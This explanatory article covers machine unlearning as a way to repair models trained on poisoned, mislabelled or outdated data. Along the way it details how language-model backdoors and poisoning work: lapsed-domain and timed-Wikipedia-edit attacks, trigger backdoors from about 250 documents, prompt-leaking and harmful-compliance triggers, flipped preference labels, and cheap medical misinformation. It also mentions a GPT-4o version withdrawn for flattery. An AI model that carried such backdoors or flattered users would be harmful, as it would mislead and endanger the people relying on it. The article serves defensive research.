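# Machine unlearning as a repair for poisoned, noisy and outdated training data

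## What machine unlearning is, and how removing bad data differs from deleting private data

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Researchers first pursued it mainly so that people could withdraw private data from models. Developers can also use it to repair a model after they discover bad data in its training set. "Bad data" here means poisoned examples that an attacker planted, noisy examples that somebody labelled wrongly, and outdated examples that are no longer true.

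Suppose an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, is trained on 50,000 small photographs with ten possible labels. Before training, an attacker turned about three pixels white near the bottom right corner of 500 photographs and changed their labels to the first category on the list. The finished model sorts ordinary photographs well, so its developers deploy it. But it puts any photograph with the white patch in that first category, whatever the photograph shows. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger is called a backdoor. Later, the developers check part of their data and find tampered images. One of the main experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is based on this situation and uses the public image collection CIFAR-10.

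Deleting the 500 files takes a moment and does nothing to the model, which no longer needs them.

### What training leaves in a model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain. During training the network processes examples, and a loss function turns the gap between its output and the desired output into a single number. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way, over and over:

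$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss on the current small batch of examples and η for the step size. Each example makes tiny changes to a great many weights, and every later step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. The finished network contains no record of which part of a weight came from which photograph.

Developers train language models in stages, and the stage at which bad data got in largely determines how much computation a full repair takes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The open model family Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Fine-tuning follows, on sample requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers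 to the same request, and makes the better answer relatively more likely while holding the model close to a reference copy. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts about 2.15 million examples in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets and about 260,000 pairs in the matching preference set. The Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) stop after preference tuning, whereas Olmo 3 goes on to reinforcement learning.

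*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's training after pre-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training total. The whole run for the 32-billion-weight version took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, and about 47 of those days went into the base model. A developer who finds bad preference pairs can return to the copy saved before preference tuning and redo a few days' work. If the bad data is in the pre-training text, the developer may have to redo the seven weeks spent on the base model and all the training that followed.

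### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The forget set *F* is the part of the training data *D* that the unlearning algorithm is given to remove, and the retain set *D* \ *F* is the rest. Retraining from scratch means running the same training procedure on the retain set alone, starting from new random weights. The forget set cannot have influenced the retrained model, so most of the field measures unlearning against that model.

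Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce two different networks. We can therefore compare unlearning with retraining only by the spread of models each would produce over many runs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard formal definition, in which unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained on the retain set. Exact unlearning is rarely possible for large models without retraining them. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights to imitate retraining with a fraction of the computation.

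How close is close enough? The usual answer borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's record. Write *T* for the training procedure, *U* for the unlearning algorithm and *W* for any collection of possible weight settings. In the form that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, *U* achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every *W*,

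$$\Pr[T(D \setminus F) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(T(D), F, D) \in W] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(T(D), F, D) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T(D \setminus F) \in W] + \delta$$

For any set of possible outcomes, the probability that retraining produces one of them and the probability that unlearning does may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if retraining produces an outcome 20% of the time, unlearning must produce it between about 18% and 22% of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

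Such a bound is hard to prove for a deep network. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that many of the guarantees hold only for convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, and that the noise they require can greatly reduce accuracy. Most approximate methods used on large models therefore have no guarantee. Their designers adjust the weights by a plausible procedure and then test the result.

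The definition also does not require the model to fail on the forget set. A network retrained without one photograph of a dog will usually still recognize that dog, because it has seen thousands of others. A successfully unlearned model should recognize it too. Unlearning has to remove only the extra knowledge the model gained from training on the photograph.

### From privacy requests to bad data

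The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, and repair was already one of their motives. They wanted systems to forget in order to protect privacy, to restore security after an attacker had polluted the training data, and to improve usability. To illustrate the usability problem, they describe a member of their lab who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept arriving on the lab member's phone even after he had deleted the search.

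Their technique suited the models of the time. Some learning algorithms depend on the data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for example, depends on counts of how many spam messages contain each word. To forget a message, one subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, Cao and Yang cut the time to forget one polluted sample from over a day of retraining to less than a second. This shortcut does not work for deep networks, which keep no such sums because each training step depends on the weights left by all the previous steps.

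For some years afterwards, research on unlearning focused mainly on privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's data-protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked what that right could mean once the data had been used to train a model. Retraining became the standard for judging unlearning because a person who asks for deletion specifies exactly which records to delete, and a model trained without those records meets the request.

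*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) replaced a single standard with separate definitions of forgetting for removing bias, resolving confusion caused by wrong labels and protecting privacy. Ken Liu divides the motives for unlearning into revoking access to data and correcting a model, and observes that correction can be useful without formal proof. A hospital that wants its scanner software to stop confusing two tissue types needs better diagnoses. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether an outsider could still infer that a certain slide was in the training set.

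### The corrective problem

Corrective unlearning, as Goel and colleagues define it, is the task of undoing the effect of all the bad data when the developers have found only part of it. Let *B* be the complete set of bad examples in the training data. The forget set *F* holds those that somebody has identified, and the identified fraction is

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|B|}$$

In the case of the tampered photographs, *B* has 500 members. If the developers check 10,000 of the 50,000 images at random, they can expect to find about 100 of the tampered ones, so α is about 0.2. Goel and colleagues assume random inspection, so that the identified examples are representative of the rest. A tip-off about one hacked website would break this assumption, because the forget set would come from that site only, and an attacker may have used several sites and more than one trigger.

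Bad data does its harm on some inputs and leaves others alone. Call the affected inputs *X_B*: for the backdoor, every image with the white patch, including images the model has never seen; for a dataset in which annotators mixed up cats and dogs, every picture of a cat or a dog. Two measures then describe the repaired model *M*, where *y* is the true label of input *x*:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \Pr[M(x) = y \mid x \in X_B]$$

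$$\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = \Pr[M(x) = y \mid x \notin X_B]$$

Corrected accuracy is the share of affected inputs that the model gets right, and retain accuracy is the share of all other inputs that it gets right. A method is better if α can be smaller before corrected accuracy falls well below that of a model retrained without any of *B*.

A model can lose the bad behaviour and still have low corrected accuracy. Suppose the repaired model is shown a dog with a white patch and, instead of answering with the attacker's category, picks one of the other nine at random. The backdoor is gone, but the answer is still usually wrong. Restoration is the return of the correct answer that the model would have given without the bad data. Some methods designed for privacy work against restoration because they deliberately push the model towards random guesses on the forget set.

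When α is below 1, retraining from scratch is no longer a reliable standard. If only 100 of the 500 tampered photographs are identified, the other 400 stay in the retain set, and a new model trained on it learns the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues found that even with 400 identified, the 100 left over, about 0.2% of the remaining images, were enough to make retraining fail. A method that imitated retraining perfectly would fail in the same way. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar threshold for existing unlearning methods, which degrade rapidly when the identified fraction is below 0.8.

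Not every kind of bad data causes such a collapse. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to regularity, meaning how much the bad examples have in common. All the tampered photographs share one patch and one label, so a model can learn the rule from a few of them and apply it to any image with the patch. Random labelling errors have no shared pattern, so a leftover photograph of a frog labelled "truck" may mislead the model on that photograph but not on others. Retraining on an incompletely cleaned set is therefore a reasonable repair for scattered mistakes but a poor one for a backdoor.

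Goel and colleagues argue that finding the remaining 400 images and then retraining may not be practical, because retraining is expensive and learning theory suggests the images may be impossible to find. Each image in their test consists of 3,072 numbers, at most 500 bad examples are known, and attackers design triggers to escape notice, so it may be impossible to learn from the known examples how to recognize the others. A model can still sometimes be repaired without finding them all. One algorithm in their comparison restored the right answers on triggered images with only a tenth of the tampered ones identified, though it failed on swapped labels and lowered accuracy elsewhere.

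Sometimes retraining is not possible. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a version of the corrective problem in which the repairer has neither the original training data nor the forget set, only a small set of corrupted examples as a stand-in. Anyone who builds on a model that another organization trained is likely to be in this position.

Deleting private records usually lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, because the records are mostly accurate and the model loses good information. Removing the influence of bad data should instead improve the model, mainly on the affected inputs and perhaps slightly on the rest, because that data misinformed it. In Goel and colleagues' backdoor test on CIFAR-10, retraining without the forget set raised retain accuracy by a modest 0.75 percentage points from 90.5%, averaged over the identified fractions. A developer who sees accuracy fall sharply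 after removing bad data should therefore suspect the removal method before accepting the loss as necessary for safety.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has been used for two different tasks. They call the first untraining, which removes the influence of the given examples and no others. They reserve unlearning for removing the whole pattern that those examples represent. Untraining should match a reference model trained on *D* \ *F*, and unlearning should match one trained on *D* \ *B*, where *B* now means every training example of the pattern. The two tasks are the same if the forget set already contains all of those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between training, which fits a finite set of examples, and learning, which generalizes to new ones.

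How far the two come apart depends on how much the model owes to each single example. One measure is the memorization score, the probability that a model gives example *i* its training label when the example was in the training data, minus that probability when it was not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim T(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim T(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model trained on it may well answer "chair", while a model that was not would almost never do so, so the photograph's score is close to 1. The photograph has little influence on how the model labels other pictures. This error calls for untraining, which removes the influence of that one example so that the model can judge the picture by what it learned from other cats. If annotators confused cats with dogs throughout the dataset, however, the errors form a pattern, and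 a developer who has found only some of them needs unlearning.

Removing a backdoor calls for unlearning, rather than untraining, in nearly every realistic case. Each tampered photograph contributes little, because the model can learn the same rule from the others. Untraining 100 of 500 tampered photographs would mean matching a model trained on the other 400, which would still have the backdoor. An algorithm could therefore barely change the weights and still untrain those 100 almost perfectly.

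The definition of unlearning is incomplete, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sketch, because a partial forget set does not determine which pattern it represents. A hundred photographs with a white patch might stand for "images with a white patch" or, if they happen to show mostly cars, for "images of cars", and an algorithm that generalizes the wrong way will damage the model. Yoon and colleagues would restrict the word "unlearning" to the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They are concerned that researchers often count a model as having forgotten something when it merely stops producing the answer, a test that a model could pass by refusing every question. The two proposals define unlearning in opposing ways, but they agree that researchers should specify which retrained model the repaired one should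 resemble.

Outdated facts are harder to classify. Triantafillou and colleagues list outdated data points under untraining, which is right for a single stale record in a database of patients or customers. But a language model usually picks up a fact from many places. Ken Liu gives the example of the sentence that Biden is the US president, which was scattered through so many news articles, books and casual messages that nobody could list every occurrence. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, see the same difficulty in defining targets for language models generally. Removing the old claim in such cases counts as unlearning rather than untraining.

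Even perfect unlearning would not fully repair a model trained on outdated facts, though. The tampered photographs hid a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given, but a model that forgets an old president's name doesn't learn the new one. The new name has to come from fresh training data or from model editing, a family of techniques that replace one stored fact with another. An edit also has to generalize, so that the model gives the new name even when the question is worded differently.

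## How bad data enters pre-training, fine-tuning and preference tuning

Bad data can enter a language model at any stage of its training, and the amount needed to cause harm varies widely. A few hundred planted documents in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens can create a backdoor, but a model can learn from preference data with a fifth of the labels wrong.

### Pre-training: web pages that change

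Pre-training text comes mostly from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker still has to get a poisoned page into a dataset used for training, and until a few years ago most research on poisoning assumed that this was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do it.

Some maintainers publish a dataset only as a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the content themselves. If a domain's owner stops paying for the name after the maintainer has looked at the content, anybody can take it over and serve different files from the same addresses. The list doesn't change, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new files. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They checked ten image datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000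 would have bought control over between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had lapsed.

Earlier experiments implanted errors in image models by poisoning about 0.01% of the data, so these budgets look sufficient. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, while someone who takes over a lapsed domain controls only the images.

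Other maintainers, such as Wikipedia's, copy a whole site at regular intervals and publish the copy as a snapshot. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a snapshot. But the copying process went through the articles in a documented order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot for good, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. A developer who later looks for the source of a model's error would have to search the snapshot, because the live article would no longer contain the edit.

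Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) applied that estimate to OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pre-training data, so tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of that data.

Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that users can reject any file that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. However, these checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture. For snapshots, copying the content in random order or delaying the copy until moderators have had time to undo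 edits would be enough. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size when they wrote.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Most early work measured poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, replacing 0.1% of the text with poisoned documents at random positions. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning and preference tuning on ordinary data, and tested whether the planted behaviour survived.

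Two of their three backdoors survived safety training. One made the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt, in up to 100% of cases. Another made it repeat the whole prompt, including any instructions its operator wanted to keep private. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. Its trigger still changed the model's answers, which often became incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had trained too little to learn a more complicated pattern. The gibberish backdoor still worked when they reduced the poison to 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

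Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models are safer because they train on more data. For example, 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 processed in training would be 5.9 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place.

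Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest pre-training poisoning experiment up to that time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio recommended by an influential study of training efficiency. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

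The implanted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. A poisoned document began as ordinary text, then came the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. To detect the behaviour, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

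A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same in both. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Dilution may also matter less than expected because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association.

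Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through training. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

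These results do not show that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial chatbot. The largest model had 13 billion weights, the behaviours were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not then put the models through realistic fine-tuning and preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a gibberish backdoor would survive those stages but a more elaborate one might not.

Because a small fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a backdoor, a developer who has to repair the model is unlikely to find them by random inspection. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents, and a random check of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including even one of the 250 poisoned ones. In the CIFAR-10 example, random inspection found a fifth of the tampered photographs. Partial removal could still work, since 100 documents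 failed to implant the backdoor. A developer who found 200 of the 250 and retrained without them would probably get a clean model. If the attacker had planted several thousand, removing the same share would still leave more than 250.

### False claims without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack was meant to affect all users, whereas a backdoor affects only those who use its trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as the areas of Texas and California, and planted conversations in which an assistant always favoured the same side of each pair. For the facts, that side was always wrong. They wrote 50 versions of each question, used 40 for the poison and kept 10 for testing. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, including on the versions they had never seen. Zhang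 and colleagues tested this attack only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so the smallest amount that works is unknown.

Filters would have trouble catching such documents. Gibberish is statistically unusual, and harmful instructions may trigger a toxicity filter, but a fluent conversation about which printer is more reliable looks like ordinary web text.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the same danger in medicine, where mistakes can injure people. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, by replacing some of it with invented medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the text was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant one million tokens of vaccine misinformation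 out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles, and it raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical language models.

That increase is modest compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, but the attack was cheap and needed no trigger. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues put the cost of generating 50,000 articles of about 600 tokens each at less than $100. They also classified the parts of The Pile by whether outsiders could add misinformation to them. They counted general web crawls, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable, and scientific abstracts and court opinions as stable. They also counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it well, although they conceded that a well-timed edit could get through. Given what Carlini and colleagues found about the snapshots,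 Wikipedia seems more vulnerable than that classification implies.

As a remedy, Alber and colleagues checked the model's output against a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check's precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five flagged passages was harmless. A filter like this stops false claims from reaching a patient but doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter still gets the misinformation.

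Pre-training text can also harm a model without containing false claims. Researchers have found that training on low-quality social media posts weakens a model's reasoning.

### What a chatbot learned and what it looked up

Because many chatbots search the web while they answer, a network of false-news sites can influence them in two ways. Its articles may enter the next pre-training set and change the weights, or a chatbot may fetch one and repeat its claims, in which case the weights play little part. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns of a related risk, hidden instructions in a fetched page that alter the model's behaviour. It rates this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf.

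Unlearning can repair only what is in the model's weights. A developer who sees a chatbot repeat a false story should ask the same question again with search turned off. If the story disappears, the developer should block the site it came from or rank it lower rather than change the model. If the story persists, the model probably picked it up in training.

The two routes can also work together. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishers could put the trigger for a gibberish backdoor on their own pages to stop chatbots from using their articles. The model would acquire the backdoor in training and then retrieve the trigger through a live search. Blocking the page would stop the gibberish, but the backdoor would remain, and another page with the same phrase could still trigger it.

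### Fine-tuning: fewer examples, more influence

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pre-training sets and shape the model's behaviour more directly, and developers check them more carefully. Developers write some of the examples themselves, buy others from contractors and take the rest from public collections.

Reusing a dataset can carry its errors into a new model. For the fine-tuning stage of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues reused the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. Some of those answers were unsafe, so the researchers had to remove them with an automatic safety classifier. Without this step, fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate the unsafe answers.

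Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise. Mistakes that share a pattern, however, are as dangerous here as in image data. If a contractor misreads the guidelines and marks every question about medicines as one to refuse, a few hundred of these examples may teach the model to refuse all such questions.

Deliberate poisoning relies on the same effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success of this backdoor still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model refused harmful requests and did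 about as well on general tests as an unpoisoned model.

For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added exactly one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The data they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about whether a large amount of additional safety training would.

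Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which only 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Souly and colleagues also mention that attackers could infiltrate the firms that supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have hardly studied how feasible that would be.

### Preference tuning: mistakes and disagreements

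Preference data records which answers people or other models rate as better. In many systems, a reward model learns from these ratings and then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. An error in the data can distort these scores, and the language model may learn to exploit the error.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab to estimate how much of the data in five public datasets is wrong. Cleanlab flags a label if it clearly disagrees with the prediction of a model fitted to other parts of the data. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

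These are estimates of suspicious labels, and the highest ones probably overstate the number of mistakes. The three datasets with low estimates all include a separate rating for every answer. The annotators of HH-RLHF only chose the better of two answers, so a preferred answer can still be bad and a rejected one can be good. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers, and if Cleanlab also judged the HH-RLHF answers one at a time, many of its flags may come from treating comparisons as ratings of single answers. Still, Zhang and colleagues had to filter out unsafe preferred answers, which shows that some of the noise is real.

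Preference data may also be flagged because annotators disagree. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs of answers. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one answer moves it to 2 PM. Nearly everyone will prefer the other answer, so a vote for 2 PM is an error. In the second pair, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Both are reasonable, and annotators choose according to what they value. *CleanRM* still assumes that a true preference exists here, and that it is for the practical answer. A developer who accepts that assumption and removes the votes for sympathy as part of data cleaning is also deciding how the assistant should behave.

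The cost of such noise to a reward model depends on how it is distributed. Let ρ(*x*) be the probability that the label of example *x* is wrong. In their paper on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues show that the average loss during ordinary training splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)\big]$$

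The first part pulls the model towards the correct label and the second towards the wrong one. When ρ(*x*) is 0.05, the correct label has 19 times the weight of the wrong one. At 0.5 the two cancel out, and the model learns nothing from the example about which answer is better. Above 0.5 it learns to prefer the worse answer. A dataset with a modest average error rate can therefore train a model to prefer worse answers to a few kinds of request, if the mistakes are concentrated there.

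Random mistakes do gradual damage, unlike a handful of poisoned documents, which can cause a sudden collapse. Pan and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels in three of the datasets and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings a reward model could explain. This share fell from 79% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer. Their training method leaves out the most suspicious examples, so ordinary training would presumably suffer more.

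### Malicious preference labels

An attacker who can choose which labels to change does more harm with fewer changes. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers from two safety datasets. They used a reward model's internal activity to find the pairs that taught it most about safety, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a small number of them. New reward models trained on the altered data scored much lower on a safety test but about the same on ordinary conversation, so a developer who tested only conversation would have missed the damage.

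Shi and colleagues also used the same ranking for repair. When they left out the pairs at the other end, which contributed least to safety or worked against it, the reward models became safer. They had the whole dataset and could retrain the reward models, which takes far less compute than pre-training a language model.

Poisoned comparisons can also implant backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite two studies of this. Rando and Tramèr attacked language models by poisoning the comparisons used to train the reward model. Fu and colleagues found in a benchmark that such attacks are feasible for preference tuning in general, including methods without a separate reward model.

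Preference data can also cause bad behavior without an attacker. Companies can gather likes and clicks from their products far more easily than careful comparisons of responses. But people tend to like flattery, so training on this feedback can make a model overly agreeable, as happened with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Statements that stop being true

A language model's pre-training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The weights don't reflect later changes, so the model will keep naming a former prime minister or giving an old price unless it can look up the current one. The training examples behind these errors were true when the developers collected them, so even a perfect fact-check at that point would not have removed them.

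Changes that happened before the cutoff can cause errors too. Suppose a company had one chief executive for eight years and another for the last year before the cutoff, and that newspapers wrote about the company equally often throughout. About 89% of the sentences that name its chief executive then name the old one. Let *q* be this share, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the old name. The average loss on the name is

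$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Without any hint of the date, a model that has learned these sentences perfectly will therefore give the old name a probability of 89%. A date in the prompt or elsewhere in the text can help the model choose correctly, but many questions contain none.

This second kind of error is easier to treat as an unlearning problem, because the training data already contains the right answer but the old statements outweigh it.

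Precautions against poisoning do little against outdated text. Alber and colleagues listed Project Gutenberg, a library of books from before 1919, as a stable source because nobody can now tamper with century-old books, but they acknowledged that the books may contain outdated medical advice. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* also lists outdated web information as something that can bias a model's output. In programming, models keep suggesting functions that newer versions of a software library have dropped.

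The table below lists, for each route, the smallest amount of bad data that researchers have found to work, the symptom, and who is most likely to notice it.

| Route | Smallest effective amount | Symptom | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: lapsed domains in image datasets | About 0.01% of the data in earlier attacks; Carlini and colleagues could have bought that much for $60 | Wrong answers on images the attacker chose | Users who check their downloads against published hashes |
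| Pre-training: documents with a trigger | 250 documents; 100 failed (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish after the trigger, normal behaviour otherwise | Almost nobody who doesn't know the trigger |
| Pre-training: false claims without a trigger | 0.001% of tokens for medical errors (Alber and colleagues); 0.1% for beliefs, the only amount Zhang and colleagues tested | Slanted or false answers on one topic, for every user | A specialist in the topic; standard tests miss it |
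| Fine-tuning: poisoned examples | 100 examples in Wan and colleagues' experiment | Chosen words count as negative | Somebody who tests those words |
| Preference tuning: mistaken labels | No clear threshold; the damage grows with the error rate (Pan and colleagues) | A less accurate reward model | Developers who compare it with carefully checked ratings |
| Preference tuning: malicious labels | A small, well-chosen part of about 102,000 pairs (Shi and colleagues) | Lower safety, unchanged conversation | Developers who test safety separately |
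| Time: statements that have become false | None needed; the world changes | Old answers, stated with confidence | Any user who knows the current answer |

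## Finding the bad data and assembling the forget set

Developers usually discover bad data by checking part of the training data, or by seeing the model give a wrong answer and looking for the examples that caused it. Either way, their forget set will probably miss some bad examples and include some good ones.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose developers audit a random 1% of a corpus that contains 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The audit finds 2.5 of them on average, and the chance that it finds none is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. The identified fraction α is about 0.01, so nearly all the poison stays in the retain set.

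Even this audit is a lot of work. If the corpus has 260 million documents, 1% is 2.6 million, which would take one person more than 20 years to read full-time at a minute each. Software is faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for.

Two or three poisoned documents can be enough to find the rest if the reader recognizes them as poison. When all the poisoned documents contain the same odd phrase, a text search will find them. The search won't work if they share no such phrase, as with 250 differently worded articles about invented side effects of a vaccine.

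Audits work better for common mistakes. If developers check 1,000 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples and find 50 wrong labels, they can estimate the error rate at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. If most of the mistakes came from one contractor, they can then check everything that contractor supplied.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The other route starts from an error in the model's behavior. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of an access system that grants administrator rights to a stranger and a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a minimum-speed sign. A user may report such an error, or the developer's testers may provoke it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares several ways of tracing a programming assistant's malicious code suggestion, once reported, to the training files responsible. One is to show a language model the report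 together with one file at a time, so the model has to run once for every file. Another groups the files by their estimated influence on the model, discards the groups that have no link to the malicious suggestion, and repeats the process on the rest.

An example influences an output to the extent that a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Measuring this directly takes one retraining per example, or 50,000 retrainings for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the difference from the trained model alone. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on a query *z′* as

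$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)$$

Here θ* stands for the trained weights, and the query is the input together with the wrong output that the model gave.

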